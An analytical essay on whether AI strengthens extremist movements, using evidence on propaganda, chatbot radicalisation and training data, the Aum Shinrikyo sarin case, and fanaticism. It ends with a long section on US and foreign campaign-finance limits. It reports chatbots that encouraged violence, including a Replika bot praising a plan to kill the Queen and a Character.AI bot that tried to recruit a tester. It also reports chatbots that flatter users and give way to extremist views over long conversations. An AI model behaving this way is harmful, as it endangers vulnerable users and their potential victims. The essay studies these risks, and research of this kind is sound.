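AI makes some propaganda quicker to produce. Showing that it also makes propaganda more effective would require evidence that more people watched it, believed it or joined because of it. Wells found little sign that terrorist material online had surged, or that AI propaganda was reaching new kinds of people or appealing to them more strongly. Broekaert and Clarke also found little evidence of larger audiences or more recruits. They add that small gains could still matter, because a handful of new supporters may include someone willing to kill.

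Experiments on political persuasion don't settle whether AI can persuade people to join a violent movement, because that is a much bigger step than giving a policy a higher rating.

A conversation might draw someone in more than a poster or video does. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, tested chatbots on Character.AI, a site where users create chatbots with custom personalities. He wrote in the Daily Telegraph in January 2024 that one chatbot, which claimed to be a senior Islamic State leader, had tried to recruit him. Character.AI said that its terms of service prohibited extremism. Hall noted that it would be hard to hold anyone legally responsible for messages that no human had written. His trial shows that members of the public could find such a chatbot, but it gives little evidence of whether the chatbot could have won over someone who was not conducting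 a test.

ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), produced with support from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines how general chatbots and "companions", which simulate friendship or romance, respond to antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. It looks at three phases: priming someone for extremist ideas, reinforcing ideas they already hold, and moving them towards action. The report follows the direction of a conversation instead of judging single answers, because a chatbot that challenges a conspiracy theory in its first reply might still give way after an hour of complaints.

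ISD concludes that chatbots create a new kind of risk because they offer private, personal conversations and often agree with the user. ISD's method can identify which chatbots respond badly and where developers should improve them, but measuring how many people have become extremists through such conversations would require following real users over time.

Chatbots might also pick up extremist ideas from their training data. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, took a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. One AI model looked for extremist texts under several definitions, and a second model checked its choices. With the most cautious of the first-stage models, between 150 and 217 texts passed both checks, depending on the definition. Mattheis, an expert on extremism, then read 30 of them. She judged ten to be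 extremist and six to be hate speech, so roughly half of the texts that passed the checks were probably one or the other. This gives about 100 texts in the whole sample:

100 ÷ 200,000 = 1 in 2,000

Dolma contains about 5 billion documents, excluding computer code, so the same rate would mean 2.5 million such texts. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, there would be 250,000. The estimate is rough because it is based on one person's reading of 30 texts, and the first model may have missed many others.

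Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, one was left-wing and none was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may be stricter about jihadist material because governments officially list many jihadist groups as terrorist organisations. Filtering out suspicious websites would miss many of the texts, which came from comments on ordinary sites. One source was an investigative archive of leaked extremist chats. The study measures extremist text in training data rather than in a chatbot's output, and later training may prevent a chatbot from repeating any of it.

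### Does AI cause more violence?

The best-known case of a chatbot encouraging an attack is from Britain. On Christmas Day 2021, a man went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged over 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot that he considered his girlfriend. When he told it that his purpose was to assassinate the queen, it called this "very wise" and told him he could succeed. He was sentenced to nine years in prison.

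The messages show that the chatbot encouraged him, but not whether he would have gone to Windsor without it. It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot made a difference when an attacker asked it for information that they could have found with a search engine. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 20 attackers every year while the share of people using chatbots rises from 10% to 60%. If attackers use chatbots as much as everyone else, the expected number with a chatbot in their history rises from 2 to 12 with no increase in attacks.

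Wells expects AI to appear in more investigations and prosecutions partly for this reason. A better test would be whether attackers who used AI planned faster, succeeded more often or caused more harm than similar attackers who did not. Police may have some of the necessary records, but the public rarely learns the details of foiled plots. Broekaert and Clarke stress that the small number of known cases partly reflects this secrecy, so it doesn't prove that AI makes no difference. In November 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would require annual government assessments of terrorists' use of generative AI. These assessments would be more useful if they also covered plots that didn't involve AI.

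### Why cheap tools do not concentrate power

A free translation tool helps a movement with 20 members more than it helps a government that already employs translators. In that sense, cheap AI narrows the gap between weak groups and strong ones. But the movement's rivals, the police, and the platforms that remove its posts can use AI too, and a tool that everyone has does not give anyone the power to make decisions for everyone else.

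AI also does not yet supply most of what these movements lack. Much practical skill comes from experience, and a group can lose it when its experts die or leave. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs became less effective near the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had been killed. A movement that wants to rule also needs people to hold territory, collect taxes and keep order. A small group can kill many people without being able to do any of this, so becoming more capable of violence is not the same as concentrating power.

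This could change if AI replaced skilled and trusted members. Broekaert and Clarke cite the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, who argues that terrorist groups face a trade-off between secrecy and efficiency. Members have to communicate to organise an attack, but every message gives the police another chance to find them. If a group could give most of the work to AI running on its own computers, it would need fewer accomplices who might make mistakes or inform on it. This would weaken a check on violent movements similar to the one that officers who refuse orders place on coups.

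Even then, the movement would need an advantage that its opponents could not quickly match. It might get one from a rich patron who paid for a large data centre, or from a sympathiser inside a frontier developer who gave it access to a model nobody else had. It could also gain a mass audience if the owner of a major platform shared its cause.

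## Aum Shinrikyo and the danger of fanatics with resources

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had the money, expertise and committed members that most extremist movements lack. On March 20, 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

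The sect had worked on chemical and biological weapons for about five years and had wanted to kill far more people. A month later, two men with very little money killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Aum's failure to kill more people despite its resources suggests what holds violent groups back and which obstacles AI might remove.

### A sect with money and scientists

Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded Aum Shinrikyo in the mid-1980s. It grew to around 10,000 members in Japan and attracted many more in Russia. People who joined its communes handed over their property, and the sect also ran businesses, including shops that sold cheap computers. Estimates of its wealth in 1995 range from several hundred million dollars to more than $1 billion.

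Asahara mixed Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas with conspiracy theories. He predicted a catastrophic war that his followers would survive, and he taught that killing people could benefit them spiritually. In 1989, members murdered a lawyer who was helping families oppose the sect, along with his wife and baby son. The next year Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all lost badly. The sect then began working on weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Its first major sarin attack, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killed eight people.

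Several senior members had scientific training. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had been a graduate student in virology, and the chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Japan executed both men in 2018, along with Asahara and ten other members.

### Why the weapons programmes fell short

The fullest account of the sect's weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2011 study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the study relies on long interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Prisoners recalling events from 15 years earlier may forget things or play down their own part. So few groups have attempted anything similar that this case has shaped much of what experts believe about the threat.

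The biological programme failed partly because the sect lacked practical skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," said Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought trained chemists could rely more on written procedures, which helps explain why the sect's chemical programme got further. Researchers call this hands-on feel tacit knowledge. An example is a baker's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready, which can't be learned just by reading a recipe.

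Danzig and colleagues found that Aum's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes, but distorted how they developed and how the leaders judged their progress. Asahara could order a new project without convincing a committee, but a disciple who believes his leader is infallible is unlikely to tell him that the project isn't working.

Secrecy also made the work harder. A sect planning mass murder cannot advertise for a specialist, ask an outside colleague for advice or publish results for others to check, as a university laboratory can. It has to choose from the people it already trusts, who may not be the best qualified, and each person it adds could inform the police or make a careless mistake.

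Few of Aum's leaders refused to take part, however. According to Danzig and colleagues, once the top members had turned to violence, they readily brought other leaders with them and persuaded, isolated or killed those who objected. This weakens the argument that a small group can't do much harm because its members will refuse. Soldiers and civil servants come from the whole population and include many people who would object to an atrocity, whereas Aum's inner circle consisted of people who had given up their families and property for Asahara.

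The police could have stopped the sect earlier but were slow to act, partly because Japanese law strongly protected religious organisations from interference. When the sect learned in March 1995 that raids were coming, it attacked the underground to disrupt them. It had to prepare in a hurry, which probably kept the number of deaths down.

After the attack, several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back at these predictions about 25 years later, when no such attack had happened. Their failure is a reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI and terrorism, although new technology can still overcome obstacles that have lasted for decades.

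### Which limits AI could weaken

Money was not the sect's problem. Skill, organisation and secrecy were, and AI might affect each of them differently.

AI models already have much of the knowledge that people can write down, and the best ones outperform experts on tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. But a model's good test answers don't show that a beginner could carry out the work with its help. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned some to use AI models and the rest to use only the internet, then watched both groups attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory. They fixed their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group.

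Only 5.2% of the AI group (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (five people), and the difference is not statistically significant. So few people succeeded that even a doubling of the success rate would probably not have been statistically significant. Pooling the separate tasks gave a best estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also compatible with no benefit. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help.

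Aum's scientists were trained, which matters more than the exact percentages. People who already know how to work in a laboratory might lack only specialised knowledge or an explanation of why an experiment keeps failing, and AI is better at providing these than at teaching manual skill. AI could therefore give a trained team more uplift, meaning benefit over the best other tools, than it gives a novice. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own model, while the laboratory trial measured what people did. The two are compatible because they concern different people and models from different years. Nobody has published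 a comparable trial with trained scientists and 2026 models.

AI's effect on organisation is harder to predict. A leader whose disciples are afraid to criticise bad plans might get a more accurate assessment from an AI. But chatbots often agree with their users, and one that praised every plan would make the sect's lack of criticism worse.

The difficulty of keeping a plot secret may be the limit that AI weakens most, because a group that gets its advice from a model on its own computers needs fewer accomplices. It would still need premises, equipment and supplies, which can attract attention, and people to do the physical work. For now, AI seems more likely to help a group that already has skilled members than to turn a few enthusiasts into another Aum.

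### Three marks of fanaticism

Aum is an extreme example of a mindset that has caused far more harm when people who held it controlled a state. Althaus and colleagues identify three marks of this mindset in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. The first is absolute certainty about facts and morals, usually based on an authority believed to be infallible, such as a holy book, a party or a leader. The second is a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them". The third is a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence.

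The most dangerous form of fanaticism combines hatred of a group, certainty and willingness to use violence. Someone who hates an ethnic group but is open to evidence may change his mind, and someone who is certain of his hatred but rejects violence may do little physical harm. Strong conviction alone is not fanaticism. Althaus and colleagues give the example of Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time but who sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

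Aum shows all three marks. Althaus and colleagues say it tried to redeem humanity by starting a global pandemic. This probably overstates what the sect could have done, because the biological agents it worked on most do not spread easily from person to person.

### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

Althaus and colleagues claim that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, parts of the Second World War, and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. They attribute the other two, the First World War and King Leopold's rule of the Congo, mainly to competition between great powers and to greed.

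They started with 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. These events killed 266 million people in total, and the ten largest account for 181 million, or 68%. The list covers deliberate mass killing and leaves out famines and epidemics that nobody intended. Several of the choices behind it affect the result:

- The Second World War appears as three separate events, all counted as fanatical. If it were one event, fanaticism would be a major driver of six of the remaining eight, and the next two events on the list would determine the new total.
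- Adjusting deaths for the size of the world's population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the count from eight to seven.
- The list includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It excludes the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people, and famines in British India that killed 25–30 million.
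- For three events in the 19th and early 20th centuries, the totals include deaths from disease and hunger because the records are poor. Direct violence may have caused only about half of the deaths in two of them.

These changes weaken the figure of eight in ten more than they weaken the broader claim that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from mass violence. The Second World War, the Taiping Rebellion and the regimes of Stalin and Mao together almost certainly killed over 100 million people, more than half of the total for the ten.

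Deciding what counts as a "major driver" is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Althaus and colleagues mean that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes. This is their own judgement, and they note that they aren't historians. They also found some fanaticism in the two exceptions, in the form of colonial racism and fervent nationalism. A cause present to some degree in nearly every case can't explain much about why some conflicts became atrocities and others did not. Finding out would require comparing fanatical movements that killed many people with ones that did not.

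An independent study, Eswaran's (2021) *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, gives the general idea some support. Using data from 1800 to 2020, Eswaran found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. But his model treats the desire for territory as the basic motive and adds identity to it, so ideology makes a war of conquest more murderous but need not have started it.

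### What critics said

Readers raised similar doubts when the essay appeared online. One argued that it was circular to filter for deliberate killing and then find fanaticism. The reply was that people also kill deliberately for land, money or personal power, as happened in the Congo, so the result was not guaranteed. This answers the circularity objection, but deliberate killing still isn't a neutral sample of what governments do to people. Excluding unintended famines also excludes many deaths for which colonial governments share the blame. One of the essay's authors responded that adding famines would change little, since ideology contributed to several of them too.

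An Indonesian scholar objected that liberal states have also taken part in atrocities. Western governments encouraged the anti-communist massacres in Indonesia in 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, and provided intelligence to support them. The author condemned the massacres but blamed fanatical anti-communism, and described the Western role as a failure to live up to liberal principles. When another reader pointed out that communists excuse their own history in much the same way, the author answered that liberal governments usually have to hide such acts from their own legislatures and press, which may later expose them, whereas Leninist parties deliberately remove those checks.

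That difference is important, but if a liberal state's worst acts count as fanaticism because they were so bad, no atrocity by a liberal state could count against the theory. The argument is more convincing as a claim about institutions that can expose and correct abuses than as a claim about which creeds are safe.

The same scholar argued that ideology can be most dangerous when it passes for neutral reason. She cited the Frankfurt School, a group of German thinkers who feared that modern societies could stay skilled at calculation and organisation but lose the ability to question what those skills were for. The author agreed that this can happen but replied that the Nazis had rejected the Enlightenment's values from the start and kept only its technology. Several readers added that people who believe they are on the side of reason may find it especially hard to notice that they have become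 fanatics. One warned that this could happen to longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future and might decide that a vast future benefit justifies almost anything now. The author shared that concern.

The objection most relevant to AI came from a reader who argued that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism happened mainly because one side was much stronger, whatever it believed. The author replied that great inequality of power can also bring peace, as it did between 1990 and 2015 when the United States had no equal, and that the values of the strongest party matter most. The reader answered that values can change, so a benevolent power is safe only while others can still restrain it. This seems right, because nobody can be sure what a ruler or a ruler's successor will believe in 20 years.

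### Why AI could make fanatical rule permanent

Over a long enough period, more open societies should do better than fanatical ones, because fanatics quarrel with one another, reject inconvenient evidence and drive talented people abroad. Nazi Germany lost many of its best physicists this way. Althaus and colleagues count only three countries whose governments clearly fit their description. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its income.

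Advanced AI could give fanatics a way to stop that process before they lose. A ruler certain he is right has no reason to leave room for later generations to disagree, and AI could help him watch everyone and put down resistance. Even without AI, the most fanatical regimes have rarely fallen to protest. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and it took foreign armies to remove the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Althaus and colleagues speculate that future technology could even remove the limit that a dictator's lifespan places on his rule. Foreign powers might be unable to intervene if AI, like nuclear weapons, made even a poor country very dangerous to attack.

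Better alignment would not help if it only made AI more obedient to a fanatical ruler. Some researchers hope to build AI that does what its user would want after learning more and thinking carefully. But Althaus and colleagues doubt that learning and reflection would change a fanatic, whose deepest wish may be to see his beliefs confirmed. Someone who thinks doubt is a sin wants to become a person with even fewer doubts. Training AI on fixed principles might work better, but only if fanatics didn't choose the principles.

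Althaus and colleagues also fear that some fanatics would use such power to inflict suffering for its own sake. They surveyed people in six countries and counted those who agreed that, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, and who gave similarly severe answers to two related questions. The share was 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These figures don't measure how many people would torture others. Agreeing with a strange hypothetical in an online survey has no consequences, the samples were not representative, and the analysis included only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents.

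### A fanatic in office or at the head of a company

A fanatic who already ran a government would avoid most of the problems that held Aum back. He could recruit the best scientists openly, classify their work and use the police to protect the project instead of hiding it from them. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme for decades, while Aum failed to produce a working biological weapon despite its wealth.

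The head of a rich company could not order arrests, but he could hire thousands of engineers who knew nothing of his aims and would leave if they found out. One team might build a data centre and another might train a model, both as ordinary commercial work. Aum's leaders, by contrast, had to convert people to their cause before trusting them with the group's weapons. A leader of a frontier developer could also use the most capable AI before anyone outside the company had seen it.

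Both would still face checks that a secret sect does not, including elections, courts, boards and journalists. Those checks work best against someone who needs other people's knowing help, and AI could reduce that need. People who are not fanatics can also be dangerous. Leopold devastated the Congo out of greed, and an opportunist with no ideology might seize power for himself. A fanatic may be worse once in power, because he is less likely to be satisfied with wealth or safety and more likely to think his opponents deserve to suffer.

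Society would struggle to identify dangerous fanatics in advance and keep them away from AI, because most people with extreme opinions never gain power, and some who do gain it become more moderate. Some do give a public warning, as Hitler did when he published *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took office. Another reader of the essay asked who would decide which ideologies count as fanatical. Fanatics would want that authority themselves, since whoever had it could use it against any opponent.

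Rules about conduct avoid much of this difficulty. A president who believes God has chosen her but obeys the courts is less dangerous than one with no religion who dismisses judges for ruling against him. A rule that nobody may command an AI workforce without independent oversight would apply to both without anyone having to examine their beliefs.

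## Limits on political money

Limits on political money apply to donors regardless of their beliefs, so nobody has to decide who counts as a fanatic. But speaking to a large audience costs money, so a limit on spending also limits speech. The long dispute over these limits is mainly about whether a state may restrict some people's political spending so that others can be heard.

### Fair value and free speech

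In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished between having a liberty and being able to use it. A cleaner and a billionaire have the same right to campaign for a new hospital, but only the billionaire can afford to make the case on television every night. Rawls accepted such differences for most liberties, but not for the political ones. He thought these should have "fair value", meaning that people should have a roughly equal chance to influence decisions and hold office, whatever their wealth or class. His reason was that public debate has limited room, so people with more money can crowd out everyone else.

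Rawls also held that limits must not depend on what people say or burden some political groups more than others, and that there must be good reason to think they will achieve their purpose.

The US Supreme Court had already rejected the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), calling it "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". It struck down the limits Congress had set on what candidates could spend and what anyone else could spend in support of them. The justices pointed out that the $1,000 limit on outsiders would have made it a crime to buy a quarter-page advertisement about a candidate in a big-city newspaper. Rawls found the decision dismaying, but the example is a good one, because anyone who wants limits has to say how high they should be, and $1,000 was very low.

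### How US law produced the super PAC

In *Buckley*, the Court let Congress limit contributions to candidates because a candidate might do the donor a favour in return. It did not allow a limit on independent spending, which pays for a message that the spender produces without consulting the candidate, because it thought this carried much less risk of a corrupt bargain.

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court extended the right to unlimited independent spending to corporations and unions, but left in place the ban on corporate gifts to federal candidates. That same year, an appeals court in Washington reasoned in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending can't corrupt anyone, neither can a gift to a group that only spends independently. That decision created the super PAC. Other courts followed it, and the Supreme Court has never reviewed it, according to the Bangor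 Daily News (2025).

A donor may now give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 per election, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits*. The same donor may give $10 million to a super PAC whose only purpose is to elect that candidate.

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court removed another limit in *NRSC v. FEC*, striking down Congress's caps on what political parties spend in coordination with their candidates. The six conservative justices formed the majority and the three liberal justices dissented. Parties could already spend unlimited amounts independently. The 2026 caps on coordinated spending ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 in a House race and from $130,600 to about $4.1 million in a Senate race, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Invalidates Limits On Political Party Coordinated Expenditures*.

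Congress had wanted to stop donors from using parties to get around the limit on gifts to candidates. A donor who had already given a candidate the legal maximum could give a larger sum to the party, which could then spend the money as the candidate wished. The Court had accepted this reasoning in 2001. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the majority now thought other rules dealt with the problem well enough. For example, a gift to the party that a donor earmarks for a particular candidate counts towards the limit on gifts to that candidate.

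The ruling makes parties more useful to large donors, but still less useful than super PACs, because a donor can give a national party committee only $44,300 a year for its general work. Skadden's *NRSC v. FEC* (2026) predicts that super PACs and politically active non-profits will remain popular.

The majority's reasoning may matter more than the result. It held that the only corruption a limit may target is an exchange of money for official action, and that access to politicians and influence over their judgement are not enough. But critics of the AI industry's donations worry most about access, which need not involve any bargain.

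The decision applied only to federal elections, but it soon affected Florida, where the state's Republican Party sued over similar state limits and the state elections commission agreed that they were unconstitutional. A federal judge approved the settlement in September, according to WLRN's *Florida's already loose campaign finance laws just got more relaxed* (2026). The limits ended weeks before the election, and no one had defended them in court.

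### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

In November 2024, Maine voters approved a $5,000 cap on gifts to groups that spend independently on elections. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who helped promote the measure, wants to overturn *SpeechNow* without asking the Supreme Court to abandon *Citizens United*. In WLRN's *Legal scholar Lawrence Lessig on how a Maine law could topple* (2026), he accepts that anyone may spend unlimited amounts of their own money, but argues that gifts to these groups can be limited.

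Suppose a mine owner offers a senator $2 million for a friendly super PAC if she supports his permit. She agrees, he pays, and the super PAC makes its advertisements without speaking to her. The spending is independent even though it follows a corrupt bargain. Lessig's real example is the 2015 indictment of Senator Robert Menendez, in which prosecutors alleged that a donor had given money to a super PAC in return for favours. Menendez denied wrongdoing and the case ended without a conviction. For Lessig, the case matters because prosecutors could describe a kind of bargain that the judges in *SpeechNow* had thought impossible.

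Opponents could answer that such a bargain is already a crime, so the cap mostly restricts honest donors. The Supreme Court rejected this argument for direct gifts in *Buckley*, because bribery laws catch only the most blatant cases. The Court's reasoning seems to apply equally to a super PAC that works for a single candidate. It is less convincing for a group that supports dozens of candidates, as the AI networks do, because each candidate has less reason to feel indebted.

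A federal court permanently blocked the Maine cap in July 2025. The court held that *Citizens United* ruled out such caps, according to a summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposes the law (*Dinner Table Action v. Schneider*, 2025). Charles Miller, a lawyer for the challengers, complained that Maine was silencing independent groups while letting party leaders raise unlimited sums (quoted in The Maine Wire, 2025). *NRSC v. FEC* strengthens that complaint because parties can now do more with their money.

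An appeals court in Boston heard the case on July 29, 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). It appears not to have ruled yet, and the cap is not in force. Under *NRSC v. FEC*, Maine would have to show that its cap is necessary and narrowly tailored to prevent corrupt exchanges. Lessig's argument is reasonable, but the current Supreme Court has shown little sympathy for limits of any kind.

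### Montana's withdrawal of corporate powers

Montana banned corporations from spending on elections in 1912, after years in which copper magnates dominated the state's politics. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 2012 because of *Citizens United* (Thomas, 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*). On November 3, 2026, voters approved a new ban, Initiative 194, by about 65% to 34%.

The new law, Initiative 194, is based on the powers of corporations, whereas *Citizens United* concerned their rights. A state creates a corporation and gives it powers, such as owning property and making contracts. An early draft of the plan, described by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), would have withdrawn all these powers and granted them again, except the power to spend on politics. Companies from other states would face the same restriction in Montana. The law also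 covers unions, trade associations and non-profits.

The Supreme Court has already rejected an argument close to this theory. The *Citizens United* majority wrote that a state can't make corporations give up their First Amendment rights in return for the legal advantages it grants them. Montana's defenders have to persuade judges that withholding a power is different from imposing such a condition.

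The theory would also permit much more than its supporters want. If a state may create corporations without the power to spend money on politics, it is unclear why it could not also create them without the power to criticise the governor, and most newspapers belong to corporations. Initiative 194 exempts news, commentary and editorials, but under this theory the exemption could be seen as a favour that a later legislature might withdraw.

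Conservative non-profits and the state Republican Party challenged Montana's law in *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen*, filed at 11:15 on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the vote, according to La Nación's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court intervenes. Hawaii passed a similar law earlier in 2026 and also faces lawsuits. Opposition to these laws isn't confined to business or the right. The US Chamber of Commerce filed one of the Hawaii suits, but the American Civil Liberties Union has also told the court that Hawaii's law violates the First Amendment, according to UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending*.

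### Countries that cap spending

Other democracies have accepted the argument that the Supreme Court rejected in *Buckley*. A Canadian law of 2000 limited election advertising by "third parties" (anyone other than a party or candidate) to C$150,000 nationally during a campaign, with no more than C$3,000 of it in any one district. Stephen Harper, who then led a conservative advocacy group and later became prime minister, challenged the limits.

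In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on third-party election spending by six votes to three. All the judges agreed that the limits restricted free expression. The majority thought the restriction was justified because, without it, the wealthiest could dominate the debate and leave voters less able to hear other views. They didn't require proof that this had happened, because Parliament's reasonable fear of it was enough. But they warned that a limit can be too low, because voters also need to hear from third parties.

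The dissenting judges thought these limits were already too low. In their view, C$150,000 would not pay for an effective national campaign, so citizens could still speak but could not reach many people. Parliament has since raised the limits. Judges who accept fair value as a goal can still disagree about whether a particular limit makes debate fairer or merely reduces it.

The United Kingdom limits spending but has no general limit on donations. A party may spend £54,010 for each seat it contests in a general election:

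632 seats in Great Britain × £54,010 ≈ £34 million

The UK limits groups that aren't parties to well under £1 million of campaign spending across the country. Spending limits prevent advertising on the American scale during the regulated period, the year before a general election. They do less to limit one donor's importance to a party, since someone who gave £20 million could pay for more than half of the largest campaign the law allows. The Representation of the People Bill, which the government introduced in February 2026, would tighten checks on where donations come from, but as introduced it did not include a general cap on their size.

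### Giving everyone money to donate

A city can also try to make influence more equal without stopping anyone from spending. In each city election year since 2017, Seattle has sent eligible residents four $25 vouchers that they can give to candidates for local office. Property taxes pay for the scheme. Candidates who accept vouchers agree to limits on their spending and on the private donations they take.

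Griffith and Noonen (2022), in *The effects of public campaign funding*, compared Seattle with other cities before and after its public funding scheme began. They estimated that the scheme increased the number of donors by 350%, so a race that would have had 100 donors had about 450. The total amount given rose by 53% and the number of candidates by 86%, while incumbents did worse. The estimates come from a few elections in one city and may partly reflect other changes in Seattle's politics, but such a large effect on donor numbers is unlikely to be an accident.

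In the scheme's first three elections, fewer than one in ten eligible residents used their vouchers. Voucher users were more representative of the city than cash donors, though richer and older residents still took part more than others. Two property owners sued, arguing that the tax made them pay for political speech they disagreed with, but the Washington Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019. The US Supreme Court set a different limit on public funding in 2011, when it ruled that a state may not give a candidate extra money each time an opponent or outside group spends more.

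Vouchers can't match a donor who keeps spending. In Seattle's 2019 council elections, each resident had $100 in vouchers, while Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group's political committee. Most of the candidates the committee supported lost, but the vouchers didn't prevent the spending. To equal a single gift of $25 million, 250,000 people would have to give all their vouchers.

### Where $25 million could go

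Maine's cap would not have applied to Marc Andreessen's $25 million gift to Leading the Future, because the group is a federal committee. If Congress had adopted the same cap for the whole country and the courts had allowed it, almost all of the gift would have been illegal:

$25,000,000 − $5,000 = $24,995,000

Leading the Future would have needed 5,000 people giving the maximum to replace the donor's contribution. It could have created more committees, but the donor would have had to give the maximum to 5,000 of them to contribute the same amount, and a well-written law would apply a single limit to linked committees.

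He could also have used the money elsewhere. The table assumes that he wanted to help the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, in both a primary and a general election, and one party's three national committees over two years. It excludes the parties' special accounts for buildings, conventions and legal costs, which have higher limits.

| Route | Most he could give | Would the public learn his name? |
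|---|---|---|
| One super PAC under Maine's cap | $5,000 | Yes |
| Direct gifts to 48 candidates | 48 × 2 × $3,500 = $336,000 | Yes |
| One party's national committees | 3 × 2 × $44,300 = $265,800 | Yes |
| A non-profit that runs issue advertisements | No limit | Usually not |
| His own advertising | No limit | Yes |

He could put $606,800, or about 2.4% of the money, through the first three routes. He could spend the rest on his own advertisements, which *Buckley* protects and Lessig accepts. That might be an improvement, because voters would see his name instead of the name of a committee, American Mission. But it would also favour the very rich over other wealthy donors, because a billionaire can hire his own campaign staff, while someone with $50,000 to give needs a group that pools donations.

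Montana's ban exempts individuals, so it would not have affected his personal gift. UA.News gives the example of Elon Musk, who could still spend his own money in Montana although Tesla and SpaceX could not. The ban would matter more to Anthropic, which gave its money as a company, and to the non-profits on both sides. It is less clear whether a company could still give through a political committee. Akintola, in *Lawsuit Challenges Montana's New Ban on Corporate, Union, and Nonprofit Spending*, thinks companies would have to, but the state Republican Party expects to lose the corporate gifts that pay for its independent spending.

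The non-profit route is the most worrying, because a cap on super PACs could push money from committees that disclose their donors to groups that keep them secret. Arizona has a partial remedy. Any group that spends more than $50,000 on advertising in a statewide campaign must name the original source of each gift above $5,000, even if the money first passed through other organisations. A federal appeals court upheld the law in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Arizona’s Bright Light On “Dark Money”*. Donors can keep their names private by forbidding the group to spend their money on such advertising.

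Michigan voters approved a broader disclosure rule in November, with 81% in favour. It would make groups register and disclose their finances if their issue advertisements mention a candidate in any way. On December 2, a federal judge suspended that part of the law for 28 days because it seemed to reach almost anyone who discusses an issue (Michigan Public's *Federal judge suspends part of Michigan ‘money out of politics’ law* (2026)). Disclosure rules are more likely than caps to survive in court, but the Michigan suspension suggests that they need to focus on large campaigns. They also do not limit how much rich donors can spend.

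### Who would lose from limits

Limits on political money often first affect groups that voters did not have in mind. Kendall Cotton, who runs the Frontier Institute, fears that a non-profit in Montana could lose its legal status for posting an ordinary opinion about a local property tax on Facebook. Cotton agrees that political spending is a problem but thinks the law is too broad, Hansen reports in *Lawsuit challenges newly passed initiative to limit corporations' political spending*. According to the Montana Secretary of State's *The Montana Plan Act*, the penalty for any violation is forfeiture of all privileges to do business in the state, though an organisation may regain them if it gives up the money and certifies that it will comply. A small charity might reasonably decide to say nothing rather than take that risk. A law with a high spending threshold would avoid most of this harm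 and still restrict a donor like Andreessen.

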